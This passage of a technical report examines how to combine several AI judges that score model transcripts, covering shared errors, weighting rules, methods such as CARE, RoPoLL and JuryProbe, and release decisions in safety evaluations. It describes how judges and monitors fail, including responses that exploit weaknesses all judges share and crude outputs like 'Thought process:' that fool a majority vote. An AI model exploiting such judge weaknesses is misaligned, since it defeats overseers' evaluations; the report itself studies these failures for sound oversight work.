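They applied it to 15 open-weight models from five families, which assessed claims from five datasets. For most of the analysis, they took each model's verdict from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families rather than the same one reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

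Part of the explanation is that two families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. After Gorbett and colleagues removed them, the correlation was still lower across families, but the share of jointly accepted false claims fell by less than a percentage point with one probe and not at all with the other.

The formula shows why diversity achieves so little here. Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims.

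| Change | Error rates | ρ | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Less correlated partner | 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Less correlated but less accurate partner | 20% and 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
| More accurate judges, same correlation | 15% and 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

A second judge from another model family is therefore a good choice only if it is about as accurate as the judge it replaces. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, disagreement from the less accurate model revealed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

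These differences are small compared with those between individual pairs, where joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An overseer would learn more by measuring a pair's joint acceptance than by checking who made the judges.

### Rubrics and legal questions

In the studies so far, the judges mostly chose between two or three labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a task closer to scoring transcripts. Each judge gave 5,003 ratings of student essays, chatbot replies and other texts, using written criteria. Three judges were fast, cheap language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Two more were "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted rating and write no text.

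Judges that work very differently can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 of Jev's most confident errors and checked how the language models had rated the same items. The language models gave the same wrong rating in 96.0% of cases, compared with 50.3% expected from how often they gave that rating to similar items. For Perplexity's Decider the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Many of Jev's errors were on items open to dispute, as human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 for which the errors could be compared with several people's ratings.

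The judges also shared a bias. On six of the seven sets with graded ratings, Jev and all three language models were harsher on average than the human raters. For the essays, people gave one of the top two grades 36% of the time, while Jev and the language models each did so at most 4.2% of the time.

Taking the median of the judges' ratings never beat the most accurate judge by a statistically significant margin. Some of the sets were small, so this doesn't show that the median was worse. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried using a language model only on items where the decision model was unsure. With the cheap language models, this gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when they chose the cut-off for "unsure" after seeing the results.

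*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer gap between a panel and its best member. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote got 84.3% right, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but majority voting works the same way in both cases.

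Shared errors account for much of this. The models' average accuracy was 74.6%, and 15 models with that accuracy and independent errors would reach at least 98% by majority vote. On a typical question that some models got wrong, 87% of those models chose the same wrong option. Some questions were unfair to all the models because they referred to a document missing from the prompt or to a court ruling issued after the models were trained.

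Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively know nearly all the answers. The figure can't support that inference, because if fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

### Evidence in favour of panels

In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed a panel of three small judges. The panel beat a single large judge across six datasets, but it did little or no better than its own best member on the three sets of questions described earlier. Kohli says they compared the panel with the average judge, but their headline comparison was with GPT-4, which wasn't on the panel. Their result is therefore compatible with Kohli's.

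*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for consensus. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Four models from different companies then solved each problem once without seeing those solutions, and Liu selected the Qwen solution whose final answer had the most support among the four models.

| Way of choosing among the twelve solutions | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | AIME 2024 (30 harder problems) | GPQA (graduate science) |
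|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B's own most common answer | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| One model scores each solution | 93.2% | 30.0% | 26.3% |
| Best of four trained verifiers | 95.6% | 56.7% | 32.3% |
| Agreement among four models | 96.6% | 56.7% | 35.9% |

The four verifiers are models that other researchers trained to recognise correct solutions. The panel matched or beat all of them without such training, although its lead over the best verifier on MATH-500 and GPQA could be due to chance.

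Liu attributes the result to less correlated errors. Repeated answers from one model had an average error correlation of 0.68, models from one family 0.52, and models from different families 0.47. To test this explanation, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated answers from a single model, keeping the number of answers and the average accuracy the same. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME 2024, but the advantage almost disappeared on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

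This is good evidence that a second model adds more than a second run of the same model, but it doesn't show that a panel of judges beats its best member. Liu's models solved the problems themselves, and the method most like an AI judge, in which one model scored each solution, did worst in the table. Liu also acknowledges that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal. Dropping either Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3.2 raised the panel's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 70% to 77%, or two more problems out of 30.

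### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from whether the majority vote is compared with the average judge or the best one. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, and the vote was 4.5 points more accurate than that average and as accurate as the best judge. On the Colombian law questions, the vote was 9.8 points more accurate than the average model but 6.2 points less accurate than the best.

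The measured correlation alone doesn't predict which panels will beat their best member. Kohli's panel did better compared with its best judge on MNLI, where the correlation was 0.39, than on SNLI, where it was 0.35. In *SynthAVE*, where the mean correlation was 0.36, the panel beat every member.

The spread of accuracy within the panel matters as well. Suppose nine unbiased judges give scores, judge 1 has an error spread of 1, the other eight have a spread of r, and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the plain average is

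(1 + 8r² + 16ρr + 56ρr²) / 81

At ρ = 0.39, the equal-weight average of nine judges has a larger error variance than judge 1 alone once r, the ratio of each other judge's error standard deviation to judge 1's, is above 1.54. With only two judges, the limit is 1.39, so a larger panel can include less precise judges and still do as well as judge 1 alone. At 0.65, the correlation Kim and colleagues found for résumé ratings, the limits are 1.23 for nine judges and 1.20 for two, so adding judges does little to make up for their lower precision.

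These measurements also show what to expect from a second judge like the one in the running example, with twice judge 1's error spread. At a correlation of 0.39 its best weight would be 0.06, and it would lower the variance by about 1%. At 0.65 its best weight would be −0.125, and the reduction would be about 4%. A plain average would raise the variance by 64% and 90%. (The figure of 0.39 comes from right-or-wrong verdicts, so it is only a rough guide for scores.)

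#### Whether wrong answers coincide

Liu's panel did well at a correlation of 0.47, higher than in any of Kohli's four tests. This was possible because a mathematics problem can have many wrong answers. If two of five models give the right number and the other three each give a different wrong one, the right answer wins with two votes. On a pass-or-fail question, the three wrong models would all give the same answer and outvote the other two.

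Liu gives a formula for how often a whole panel agrees on the same wrong answer. It assumes that every problem has its own difficulty, which creates the error correlation, and that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer with probability s. For M models with average accuracy a,

P(all give the same wrong answer) = s^M × product over j from 0 to M − 1 of ((1 − a)c + j)/(c + j), where c = 1/ρ − 1

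If four models are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.47, all four are wrong 6.4% of the time, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent. If half of all wrong answers are the same tempting one, all four give that answer only 0.4% of the time. A pass-or-fail verdict can be wrong in only one way, so all four give the same wrong verdict 6.4% of the time.

Models can agree on the same wrong answer even when a question has many options. Liu's four models did so on 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark with up to ten options per question. The reliability of a unanimous verdict varies greatly with the kind of item, so an overseer can't assume that a rate measured on one kind applies to another. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro.

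#### Finding the best judge in advance

A comparison with the best judge favours that judge, because the researcher picks it using the same items that measure its accuracy. This matters most when the judges have similar accuracy. On Kohli's 1,000 MNLI items, each judge's accuracy relative to the others has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Qwen3-32B's true accuracy is therefore probably about a point below the measured 71.8%, which would put the majority vote slightly ahead. But chance variation of this size can't explain the best judge's 6.5-point lead on SNLI.

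The best judge can also change with the task. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench. An overseer who chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its results on SNLI and then used it alone on MNLI would have been right 68.3% of the time, 3.7 percentage points below the majority vote.

The problem is smaller with labels for the right kind of item. If two judges are each wrong on about 20% of items and their errors have a correlation of 0.35, a 6.5-point difference in accuracy between them would exceed two standard errors after about 200 labelled items. Separating the two best judges on MNLI, which were 1.7 points apart, would take about 3,500 labelled items, but choosing the wrong one would lower accuracy by only 1.7 points.

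## Estimating shared errors and correcting for them

The best weights depend on s1, s2 and ρ, and an overseer can estimate these only by comparing the judges' scores with known answers. A few dozen labelled items leave the weights uncertain. An overseer with no labels has to make an assumption about the judges instead, and several methods for AI judges rest on such an assumption.

### Estimates from labelled items

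Suppose people have worked out the true values of n transcripts that both judges have scored. The overseer can then estimate the judges' biases, error spreads and error correlation with the same calculations used for the eight transcripts.

With 50 labels and normally distributed errors, an estimated correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.85. (The quantity ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), and converting its interval back gives these limits.) This uncertainty matters in the running example because weights of 1.25 and −0.25 beat judge 1 alone only if ρ is above 0.65. The weighted combination would have a variance of 0.75 at a true correlation of 0.85 but 1.06 at 0.60, compared with 1 for judge 1 alone. Raising the lower limit above 0.65 takes about 100 labels.

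The overseer can also estimate the weight directly. Since the best weights come from predicting judge 1's error from the gap between the scores, a regression of that error on the gap gives judge 2's weight with its sign reversed. The weight's standard error is about

√(V / (D(n − 3)))

where V is the variance at the best weights and D is the variance of the gap. With 50 labels this is 0.096, so the 95% interval runs from −0.44 to −0.06. The overseer can be fairly sure that the weight is negative, though not of its size.

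Estimating the weight from n labelled transcripts adds V/(n − 3) to the error on average. With 50 labels this is 0.019, so the overseer keeps about 85% of the 0.125 gain from adding judge 2. With ten labels the added error cancels the whole gain. For k judges the average added error is V(k − 1)/(n − k − 1), so with 50 labels it is 2% of V for two judges, 20% for nine and 66% for twenty. These results assume that the labelled transcripts are a random sample of those the overseer will score.

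#### When the labels are noisy

Human ratings have errors too. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that if the label equals the true value plus independent noise with variance τ², that noise enters both judges' apparent errors. It adds τ² to the variance of each and to their covariance, just as a shared error would. If τ² is 0.5, two judges whose errors are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, appear to have errors with a correlation of 0.19.

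Noise of this kind does not change the best weights. In the running example, the apparent variances become 1.5 and 4.5 and the apparent covariance becomes 2, so the formula gives (1.5 − 2)/(1.5 + 4.5 − 4) = −0.25, as before. But the overseer would estimate the combined score's variance as 1.375, when it is really 0.875.

Two sets of labels with unrelated noise would solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab calculate the judges' errors once against each set and take the covariance between the two versions, in which the label noise averages out. Such sets are hard to find. When they used ratings from two AI models of different families in place of labels, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model rated quality poorly on the open-ended prompts. The method would also fail if the raters had read the judges' verdicts,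 as the rater in Ahlqvist and colleagues' study had.

### Trimming, shrinking or dropping the second judge

Winkler and Clemen (1992) observed in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* that weighted averages of forecasts that allow for accuracy and dependence tend to do poorly in practice, and identified unstable weight estimates as an important reason. The standard error formula shows that this instability is worst when D is small. If two judges both have a spread of 1 and independent errors, 50 labels give a weight with a standard error of 0.07. At a correlation of 0.95, the standard error is 0.46, because the gap between the scores contains little information.

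Extreme weights such as 3 and −2 do less damage than their size suggests while conditions stay the same. When D is small, the two scores nearly coincide, so these weights give almost the same answer as equal ones, and the expected loss is still V/(n − 3). The weights become dangerous when conditions change. For example, if an update makes judge 1 half a point harsher, a weight of 3 shifts the combined score by a point and a half.

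A common remedy is trimming, which replaces any weight below a threshold with the threshold itself and rescales the others so that all still sum to one. Radchenko and colleagues explain that trimming moves the weight away from its best value on average but makes it vary less from sample to sample, so it helps when the second effect is larger. They see no reason why the threshold should be zero. In one of their simulations, with 30 observations and a best weight of −0.29, a threshold of −0.26 gave the most accurate forecasts.

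In their example of three forecasts, the best weights are 1.6, −0.2 and −0.4, which give a variance of 0.46. Trimming at a threshold of −0.1 changes the weights to 1.2, −0.1 and −0.1 and raises the variance to 0.73. Trimming at zero would leave only the best forecast, with a variance of 1.00, so the milder trim keeps half of the reduction in variance.

Radchenko and colleagues choose the threshold by estimating weights on the earlier part of the record and checking which threshold works best on the later part. On the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, this improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation, more than 20% for unemployment and up to 20% for GDP growth. The best threshold was often not zero, and allowing slightly negative weights could improve on trimming at zero by more than 10%.

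Another remedy is shrinkage, which moves the estimated weights partway towards equal weights. The overseer can also drop the second judge. The table below compares these options for an overseer with only 20 labels. The first pair of judges is the running example. The second pair has the same correlation, but its judges are equally precise. The values are approximate and assume normally distributed errors.

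| Rule | Variance with s2 = 2 | Variance with s2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated weights, unchanged | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Trimmed at −0.1 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Trimmed at zero | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Moved halfway to equal weights | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| Plain average | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| Judge 1 alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Shrinking towards equal weights is a good idea only if equal weights are roughly right. In the running example, moving more than about a third of the way makes the pair less accurate than judge 1 alone. Trimming at zero nearly always drops judge 2 in that example, so the overseer could skip running it. Trimming at −0.1 is never the best option in the table, but it is close to the best for the first pair and does no harm for the second, so it suits an overseer who is unsure which kind of pair they have.

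### Weights that vary from item to item

A fixed weight treats judge 2 as equally informative about every transcript. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) lets the weights change with the item, using the probability a language model assigns to each permitted score. Two judges may both answer 4, one with near certainty and the other with its probability spread across 3, 4 and 5.

JudgeMoE takes these probabilities from six small open-weight judges. A small neural network, trained on items that people have scored, gives each judge a weight for each item. For each possible score, the method raises each judge's probability to a power proportional to that judge's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales these products to sum to one. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by these pooled probabilities. The main requirement is plenty of labelled items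 from the task at hand.

Liu and colleagues tested JudgeMoE on five datasets, each with a 1–5 and a 1–10 scale, and measured how well it ranked items compared with people.

| Method | Mean rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.304 |
| Fixed weights based on the errors' covariance | 0.341 |
| Best single judge in each test | 0.341 |
| JudgeMoE | 0.383 |

The lead over equal weights is clear, but the other two differences could be due to chance. After six more tests, JudgeMoE's average lead over the best single judge was 0.039 and statistically significant, while its lead over the covariance-based weights was 0.025 and still inconclusive. There was little to gain from combining the judges because the average correlation between their errors was 0.78. On one dialogue dataset, the correlation reached 0.95 and the fixed weights beat JudgeMoE.

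In some of the failures, an extra judge made the conclusion worse. On translations rated from 1 to 5, the best judge had a rank correlation of 0.141 with human scores, while JudgeMoE had 0.038, largely because of one weak judge. Multiplying probabilities lets any single judge make the whole product small by assigning a probability near zero. When Liu and colleagues kept only two judges and retrained, JudgeMoE's correlation rose to 0.165.

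Adding a strong judge could also lower a panel's score. COMET, a specialised translation metric, scored 0.433 alone on the 1–10 scale, but adding it to a JudgeMoE panel lowered the panel's score from 0.247 to 0.162. Adding new prompts for the same two models raised the average error correlation from 0.80 to 0.85 and lowered the rank correlation from 0.405 to 0.388.

The most useful result for an overseer may be the simplest, which is that validation data can help decide whether and how to combine judges. On eight tests with separate validation data, Liu and colleagues used those data to choose between a single judge, fixed weights on all judges, fixed weights on a subset and JudgeMoE. This averaged 0.373, compared with 0.337 for always using fixed weights on all judges, 0.315 for always using JudgeMoE and 0.275 for always using the judge that did best in validation.

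### Why scores alone are not enough

Without labels, the overseer has only the scores, and many accounts of the judges' errors fit the same scores. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding a quantity h to the true values and subtracting it from every judge's error, where h can be any quantity that varies between items and averages to zero. Every score stays the same, and so does every difference between judges.

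Here are three accounts of the eight transcripts from the start of the report. All three fit both judges' scores perfectly.

| Account | True values, A to H | Judge 1's error variance | Judge 2's error variance | Judge 2's best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original one | 4, 6, 3, 5, 5, 4, 7, 2 | 1 | 4 | −0.25 |
| Judge 1 is always right | 5, 7, 4, 6, 4, 3, 6, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Judge 2 is always right | 7, 8, 4, 5, 2, 1, 7, 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

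The variance of the gap is 2 in every row, and the scores provide no other information about the errors. Scoring more transcripts would make the estimate of this variance more precise but would not show which account is correct. Adding judges would provide more gaps, but an error shared by all the judges would still cancel out of every gap.

A method that works without labels therefore needs an assumption that doesn't come from the scores. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that errors are independent given the truth, and Ising models assume a particular form of dependence. CARE makes an assumption about what the judges have in common, and RoPoLL makes one about how many of them are sound.

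### CARE: separating quality from shared tastes

CARE assumes that a few hidden influences affect many judges at once. One is quality, and the others are confounders such as length, which affect the scores but aren't part of what the overseer wants to measure. Zhao and colleagues developed two versions and presented them at ICML 2026.

The version for numerical scores, CARE-SVD, starts from the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and inverts it. The inverse, Θ, shows which pairs of judges remain linked after allowing for all the others. CARE then looks for two matrices S and L that minimise

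½‖Θ − (S − L)‖² + γ(‖S‖₁ + τ‖L‖\*)

The first term keeps S − L close to Θ. The penalty on S favours direct links between only a few pairs of judges, and the penalty on L favours a small number of influences that affect many judges. γ and τ set the strength of these penalties. Each eigenvector of L then describes how strongly one hidden influence affects each judge. CARE treats the strongest influence as quality and weights the judges by how much they respond to it.

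The version for verdicts and preferences, CARE-Tensor, uses S to sort the judges into three groups that seem independent once the hidden influences are fixed. It then estimates those influences from how the three groups' scores vary together. Neither version can estimate much from two judges, because their scores provide only two variances and one covariance. Zhao and colleagues used 11 to 20 judges.

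On all six datasets with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had a smaller average error than the other methods tested, and its error was 17% lower overall than the plain average's. The headline figure of 26.8% is CARE's reduction in error compared with a majority vote on one dataset, UltraFeedback. Compared with the plain average on the same dataset, the reduction was 9%.

Results on the other six datasets depended on the version of CARE. CARE-Tensor matched human preferences between summaries 81.4% of the time, against 71.8% for the best rival. But on preferences between Reddit answers, CARE-SVD was right only 54.3% of the time, against 63.4% for the plain average. An overseer without labels has no sure way to tell which version to trust. Zhao and colleagues also don't compare CARE with the best single judge.

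The hidden influences can be informative. On a set of peer reviews, one of them had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. CARE also resisted some crude attacks. When a wrong answer consisted only of the words "Thought process:", a majority vote accepted it 67% of the time and CARE-Tensor never did. When the answer was only the word "Solution", CARE-Tensor accepted it 37% of the time and the majority vote 56%.

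CARE can go wrong when it chooses which influence to call quality. If the judges' scores vary more with length than with quality, length is the strongest influence, and CARE would weight the judges by how much their scores rise with length. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a few human ratings, which means the method needs some labels after all.

More fundamentally, CARE can separate two influences only if they affect the judges in different proportions. The proof assumes that these patterns of influence are orthogonal, though small departures do little harm. In the simplest case, where all judges respond equally to quality and have the same amount of individual noise, orthogonality means that a confounder raises some judges' scores and lowers others' by the same total, so a plain average would already cancel it. If length raised every judge's score equally, CARE could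 not distinguish its effect from that of quality.

### RoPoLL: outvoting a corrupted judge

*RoPoLL* deals with a different failure, in which a judge occasionally returns something absurd. For instance, a refusal or a badly formatted answer may be recorded as a score of zero. *RoPoLL* found that this happened in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark, but its smallest model failed on 33% of items in a multilingual benchmark. Averaging the judges' scores carries part of every such error into the result, however large the error is.

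RoPoLL replaces the average of the judges' scores with their geometric median, the point whose total distance from the scores is smallest. When each judge scores an item on several qualities, such as correctness and helpfulness, the distance covers all of them together. To find the median, RoPoLL starts at the average, weights each judge by one over its distance from the current point, recalculates the average with those weights, and repeats. With a single quality, the result is an ordinary median. If three judges give 4, 5 and 10, the average is 6.3 and the median is 5.

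The method assumes that most judges are sound on any given item and that their errors average to zero. It needs no labels and no estimate of how often judges fail. It needs at least three judges, because with only two, any value between their scores is an equally good median.

RoPoLL tested this by replacing some of the judges' scores with corrupted ones. With 30% of scores replaced by random extremes, a panel of three small models had a typical error of 1.18 points using the geometric median and about 1.45 using the average. A single model with almost 18 times as many parameters as the whole panel had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. When the replacements were all zeros or mirror images of the true scores, the two methods differed by at most 0.3 points. Without corruption, the geometric median raised the error by up to 6.4%. When the replacements were the true scores plus mild,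 unbiased noise, the average was slightly better.

These tests corrupted each judge's scores separately, so most items still had a majority of sound scores. At a rate of 30%, two or more of three judges fail together on about 22% of items. When judges share errors, the median can be less accurate than the average. Suppose a transcript deserves an 8, but two judges miss the point and give it a 1, while the third gives it an 8. The average is 3.3 and the median is 1. Taking the median protects against a single bad judge by limiting the effect of an outlying score, but here the outlying score is the correct one.

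### JuryProbe: checking agreement against a reference

An overseer can find out when the judges' agreement is untrustworthy and then consult something other than the judges, instead of correcting their scores. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) does this for panels of three small models that decide whether short factual claims are true.

JuryProbe tests a panel of three judges on claims known to be false. It measures the correlation between the judges' misses and compares how often all three accept a false claim with the rate expected if they erred independently. It flags the panel if the correlation is above 0.15, the ratio is above 1.5 and a permutation test shows that the excess is unlikely to be chance. If it flags a panel, the same judges recheck every claim that a majority accepts, this time with a trusted reference text, while rejected claims stay rejected.

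When each false claim had an altered number, the correlation between the judges' misses was 0.40, and all three judges were fooled 3.1 times as often as expected on the claims that a stronger model could recognise as false. When a name was altered instead, the correlation was 0.37 and the ratio was 18.1. A high ratio can be misleading on its own because unanimous errors may still be rare. For another kind of alteration, the ratio was 55, but all three judges accepted only 0.3% of the claims.

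| Policy | Altered numbers: false claims accepted | Altered numbers: true claims accepted | Altered names: false claims accepted | Altered names: true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without references | 42.7% | 58.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| JuryProbe | 0% | 58.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Reference for every claim | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

JuryProbe made about half as many reference checks as the last policy on altered numbers, and even fewer on altered names, but it couldn't correct the panel when it rejected true claims. The improvement came from the references, and JuryProbe measures correlation only to decide whether to turn the checking on. Zhou and Lin also ran a policy that checks every accepted claim without measuring correlation. In all 34 trials where they ran both policies and JuryProbe flagged the panel, the two policies made identical decisions.

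Skipping reference lookups when JuryProbe doesn't flag the panel can save money. On claims that contradicted themselves, JuryProbe never flagged the panel, which avoided lookups for about 85 of every 300 claims. The panel accepted 1.3% of the false claims, and checking the claims it accepted would have reduced that to 0.9%.

Giving judges a reference assumes that the reference is right and that they no longer make the same mistakes once they see it. On scientific claims, the three judges never all accepted the same false claim once they had references, but their remaining misses were still correlated. On self-contradictory claims, where the reference covered the facts but not the claim's internal logic, always giving the judges a reference raised the share of false claims they accepted to 13.8%.

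The main harm from poor references is that the panel rejects more true claims. When a basic keyword search supplied three sentences per scientific claim, the panel's acceptance rate fell from 21.1% to 2.1% for false claims, but also from 59.5% to 32.6% for true ones. A passing test result can also go out of date. After Zhou and Lin replaced all the self-contradictory claims with altered numbers, a panel that had passed the original test accepted 42.9% of the false claims. Regular testing with fresh labels would have caught the change.

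### Choosing outputs by the judges' scores

Shared errors do more harm when a system generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest combined score, because this favours responses that the judges overrate. Noise affects which response comes first, but a bias that is equal for every response no longer matters because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

Suppose an overseer uses the judges from the running example to choose the best of 32 responses. A higher score means a better response, and true quality has a standard deviation of 1.5 across responses. If the judges' errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, the three scoring rules give the following results.

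| Scoring rule | Error variance | Chosen response's true quality above the average response | How much its score overstates its quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 alone | 1.00 | 2.58 | 1.15 |
| Plain average | 2.00 | 2.26 | 2.01 |
| Best weights | 0.875 | 2.63 | 1.02 |

A perfect judge would pick a response 3.10 points above average. Neither judge in this example is biased, but the winning response's score is at least a point too high under every rule.

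Afrin and Shihab derive a general upper limit for this effect. If the combined error has variance v and its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the best of K responses is overrated on average by at most

shared bias + √(2v ln K)

The limit for judge 1 at K = 32 is 2.63, well above the 1.15 in the table, so the limit is cautious. Increasing the search from 32 responses to 1,024 raises it by only 41%. A response can get a high score and unanimous support by exploiting a weakness that all the judges share.

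They also compared ways of combining scores on real responses. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges picked one answer per problem. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems.

| Rule for choosing the answer | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge on earlier problems | 7.5% |
| CARE | 9.2% |
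| Plain average | 10.0% |
| Weights based on the errors' covariance | 10.8% |

None of the rules differed from the plain average by more than chance could explain, but there were so few correct answers to find that the test could have missed a real advantage for one of the weighting rules. The five judges' average found a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a typical single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overrated the chosen answers less.

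Afrin and Shihab also designed a guarantee that doesn't assume the errors are normally distributed. It uses two independent sets of labels to calculate an upper limit on v, and uses that to limit how overrated the chosen answer can be. With 80 labelled pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to rule anything out. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

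## Adding a second judge to a safety evaluation

Suppose an overseer must decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Judge 1 has scored 100 transcripts, and the release rule requires an average of at least 7. Unlike in the earlier examples, a higher score means a safer transcript. The overseer worries that judge 1 scores the model too high, so they add a second judge that a colleague has set up to be strict. It scores every transcript one point too low (b2 = −1). Otherwise the two judges are the same as in the running example.

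The overseer uses the best weights, 1.25 and −0.25, without knowing how strict judge 2 is. Because judge 2's weight is negative, its strictness raises the combined score by 0.25, which is the reversal described earlier.

Suppose the model deserves an average of 6.9, so it should narrowly fail. The table shows how often it would pass anyway if the errors are normally distributed and independent from one transcript to the next. The last two columns show the same rates with a lenient judge 2, which scores every transcript one point too high.

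| Rule | Noise variance per transcript | Shift from strict judge | Shift from lenient judge | Model wrongly passes, strict judge | Model wrongly passes, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 alone | 1.00 | none | none | 16% | 16% |
| Best weights | 0.875 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 95% | almost never |
| Best weights, none below zero | 1.00 | none | none | 16% | 16% |
| Plain average | 2.00 | −0.5 | +0.5 | almost never | over 99% |

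Under the best weights, adding the second judge makes a wrong release nearly certain. The lenient judge makes the model look less safe. That happens to give the right answer here, but about 95% of the time it would fail a model that deserved a score of 7.1. A rule that forbids negative weights gives judge 2 zero weight in both cases.

Only the plain average uses the second judge's strictness to make the result more cautious, but it also doubles the noise variance. An overseer who wants a safety margin can get the same one by subtracting half a point from judge 1's average. This adds no noise, and readers can see how large the margin is.

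### Why averaging over items matters

On a single transcript, the best weights still beat judge 1 alone despite the strict judge, with a mean squared error of 0.94 against 1.00. Over 100 transcripts they are seven times worse, 0.071 against 0.010. Averaging over n items with independent errors divides the noise variance by n and leaves the bias as it was. The two mean squared errors are

pair: 0.875/n + (1.25b1 − 0.25b2)²

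judge 1 alone: 1/n + b1²

so each single-item break-even bias from the earlier section shrinks by a factor of √n.

| Number of items | Standard error, judge 1 alone | Standard error, pair | Pair is worse if only judge 2 is biased, by more than | Pair is worse if only judge 1 is biased, by more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.41 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.094 | 0.14 | 0.047 |
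| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.015 |

Biases this small are hard to detect from the evaluation's own scores. Judge 2's break-even bias always equals one standard error of the average gap between the judges, so a bias just large enough to do harm looks like chance variation. A bias of a full point is easy to detect because, over 100 transcripts, it is seven standard errors from zero.

Correcting for the gap improves the scores of individual transcripts, but not the overall average. If the overseer shifts judge 2's scores until the two judges' averages match, any weights that sum to one give exactly judge 1's average. To improve the average at these weights, the overseer would have to estimate the gap from more than 100 other transcripts, and adding those transcripts to the evaluation for judge 1 to score would help far more.

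Two things weaken the contrast between noise and bias. First, transcripts often come in families, such as ten variations on each of ten scenarios. If the correlation within a family is 0.3 for judge 1's errors, judge 2's errors and the gap, the 100 transcripts are equivalent to about 27 independent ones, and judge 2's break-even bias rises to 0.27. Second, if the transcripts are a sample of what the model might do, the choice of transcripts adds uncertainty. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1.5, as in the eight transcripts, an unbiased second judge lowers the total variance only from 0.0325 to 0.0313.

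### Reports that give one average score

A single average doesn't show whether a model became safer or a judge changed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists one average per model on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.98 for GPT-5. Under the two-judge design that Kaiyom and colleagues described in 2024, a bias of 0.025 toward GPT-5 in one judge's scores would be enough to produce this 0.01 difference.

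When a reader compares models, a judge's bias cancels out only if it is the same for every model. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had three models judge 3,000 chatbot messages about mental health and similar topics, written by models from the same three companies as the judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored messages from Google's model 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5. Part of this is general leniency, because Gemini also scored other companies' messages about 0.56 points higher. The remaining 0.4 or so would distort a comparison between companies, and a plain average of the three judges would keep a third of it.

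A report can avoid most of this ambiguity by printing each judge's average and weight beside the combined score. A reader who distrusts one judge can then recalculate the result. The report should also give each judge's bias relative to human labels, if anyone has measured it.

### How far judges of harmfulness depart from human labels

Measured biases are often many times the break-even values above. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) reports the most pessimistic results. Researchers tried in several ways to elicit harmful content from four open-weight models, and kept only the responses that a first automated judge flagged as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these responses and found 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

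The judges also tended to be wrong on the same responses. When all the other judges got a response wrong, the remaining judge was right only 17% to 30% of the time. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right at its usual rate of a little over 50%. The average of the judges' scores didn't clearly agree with the human ratings.

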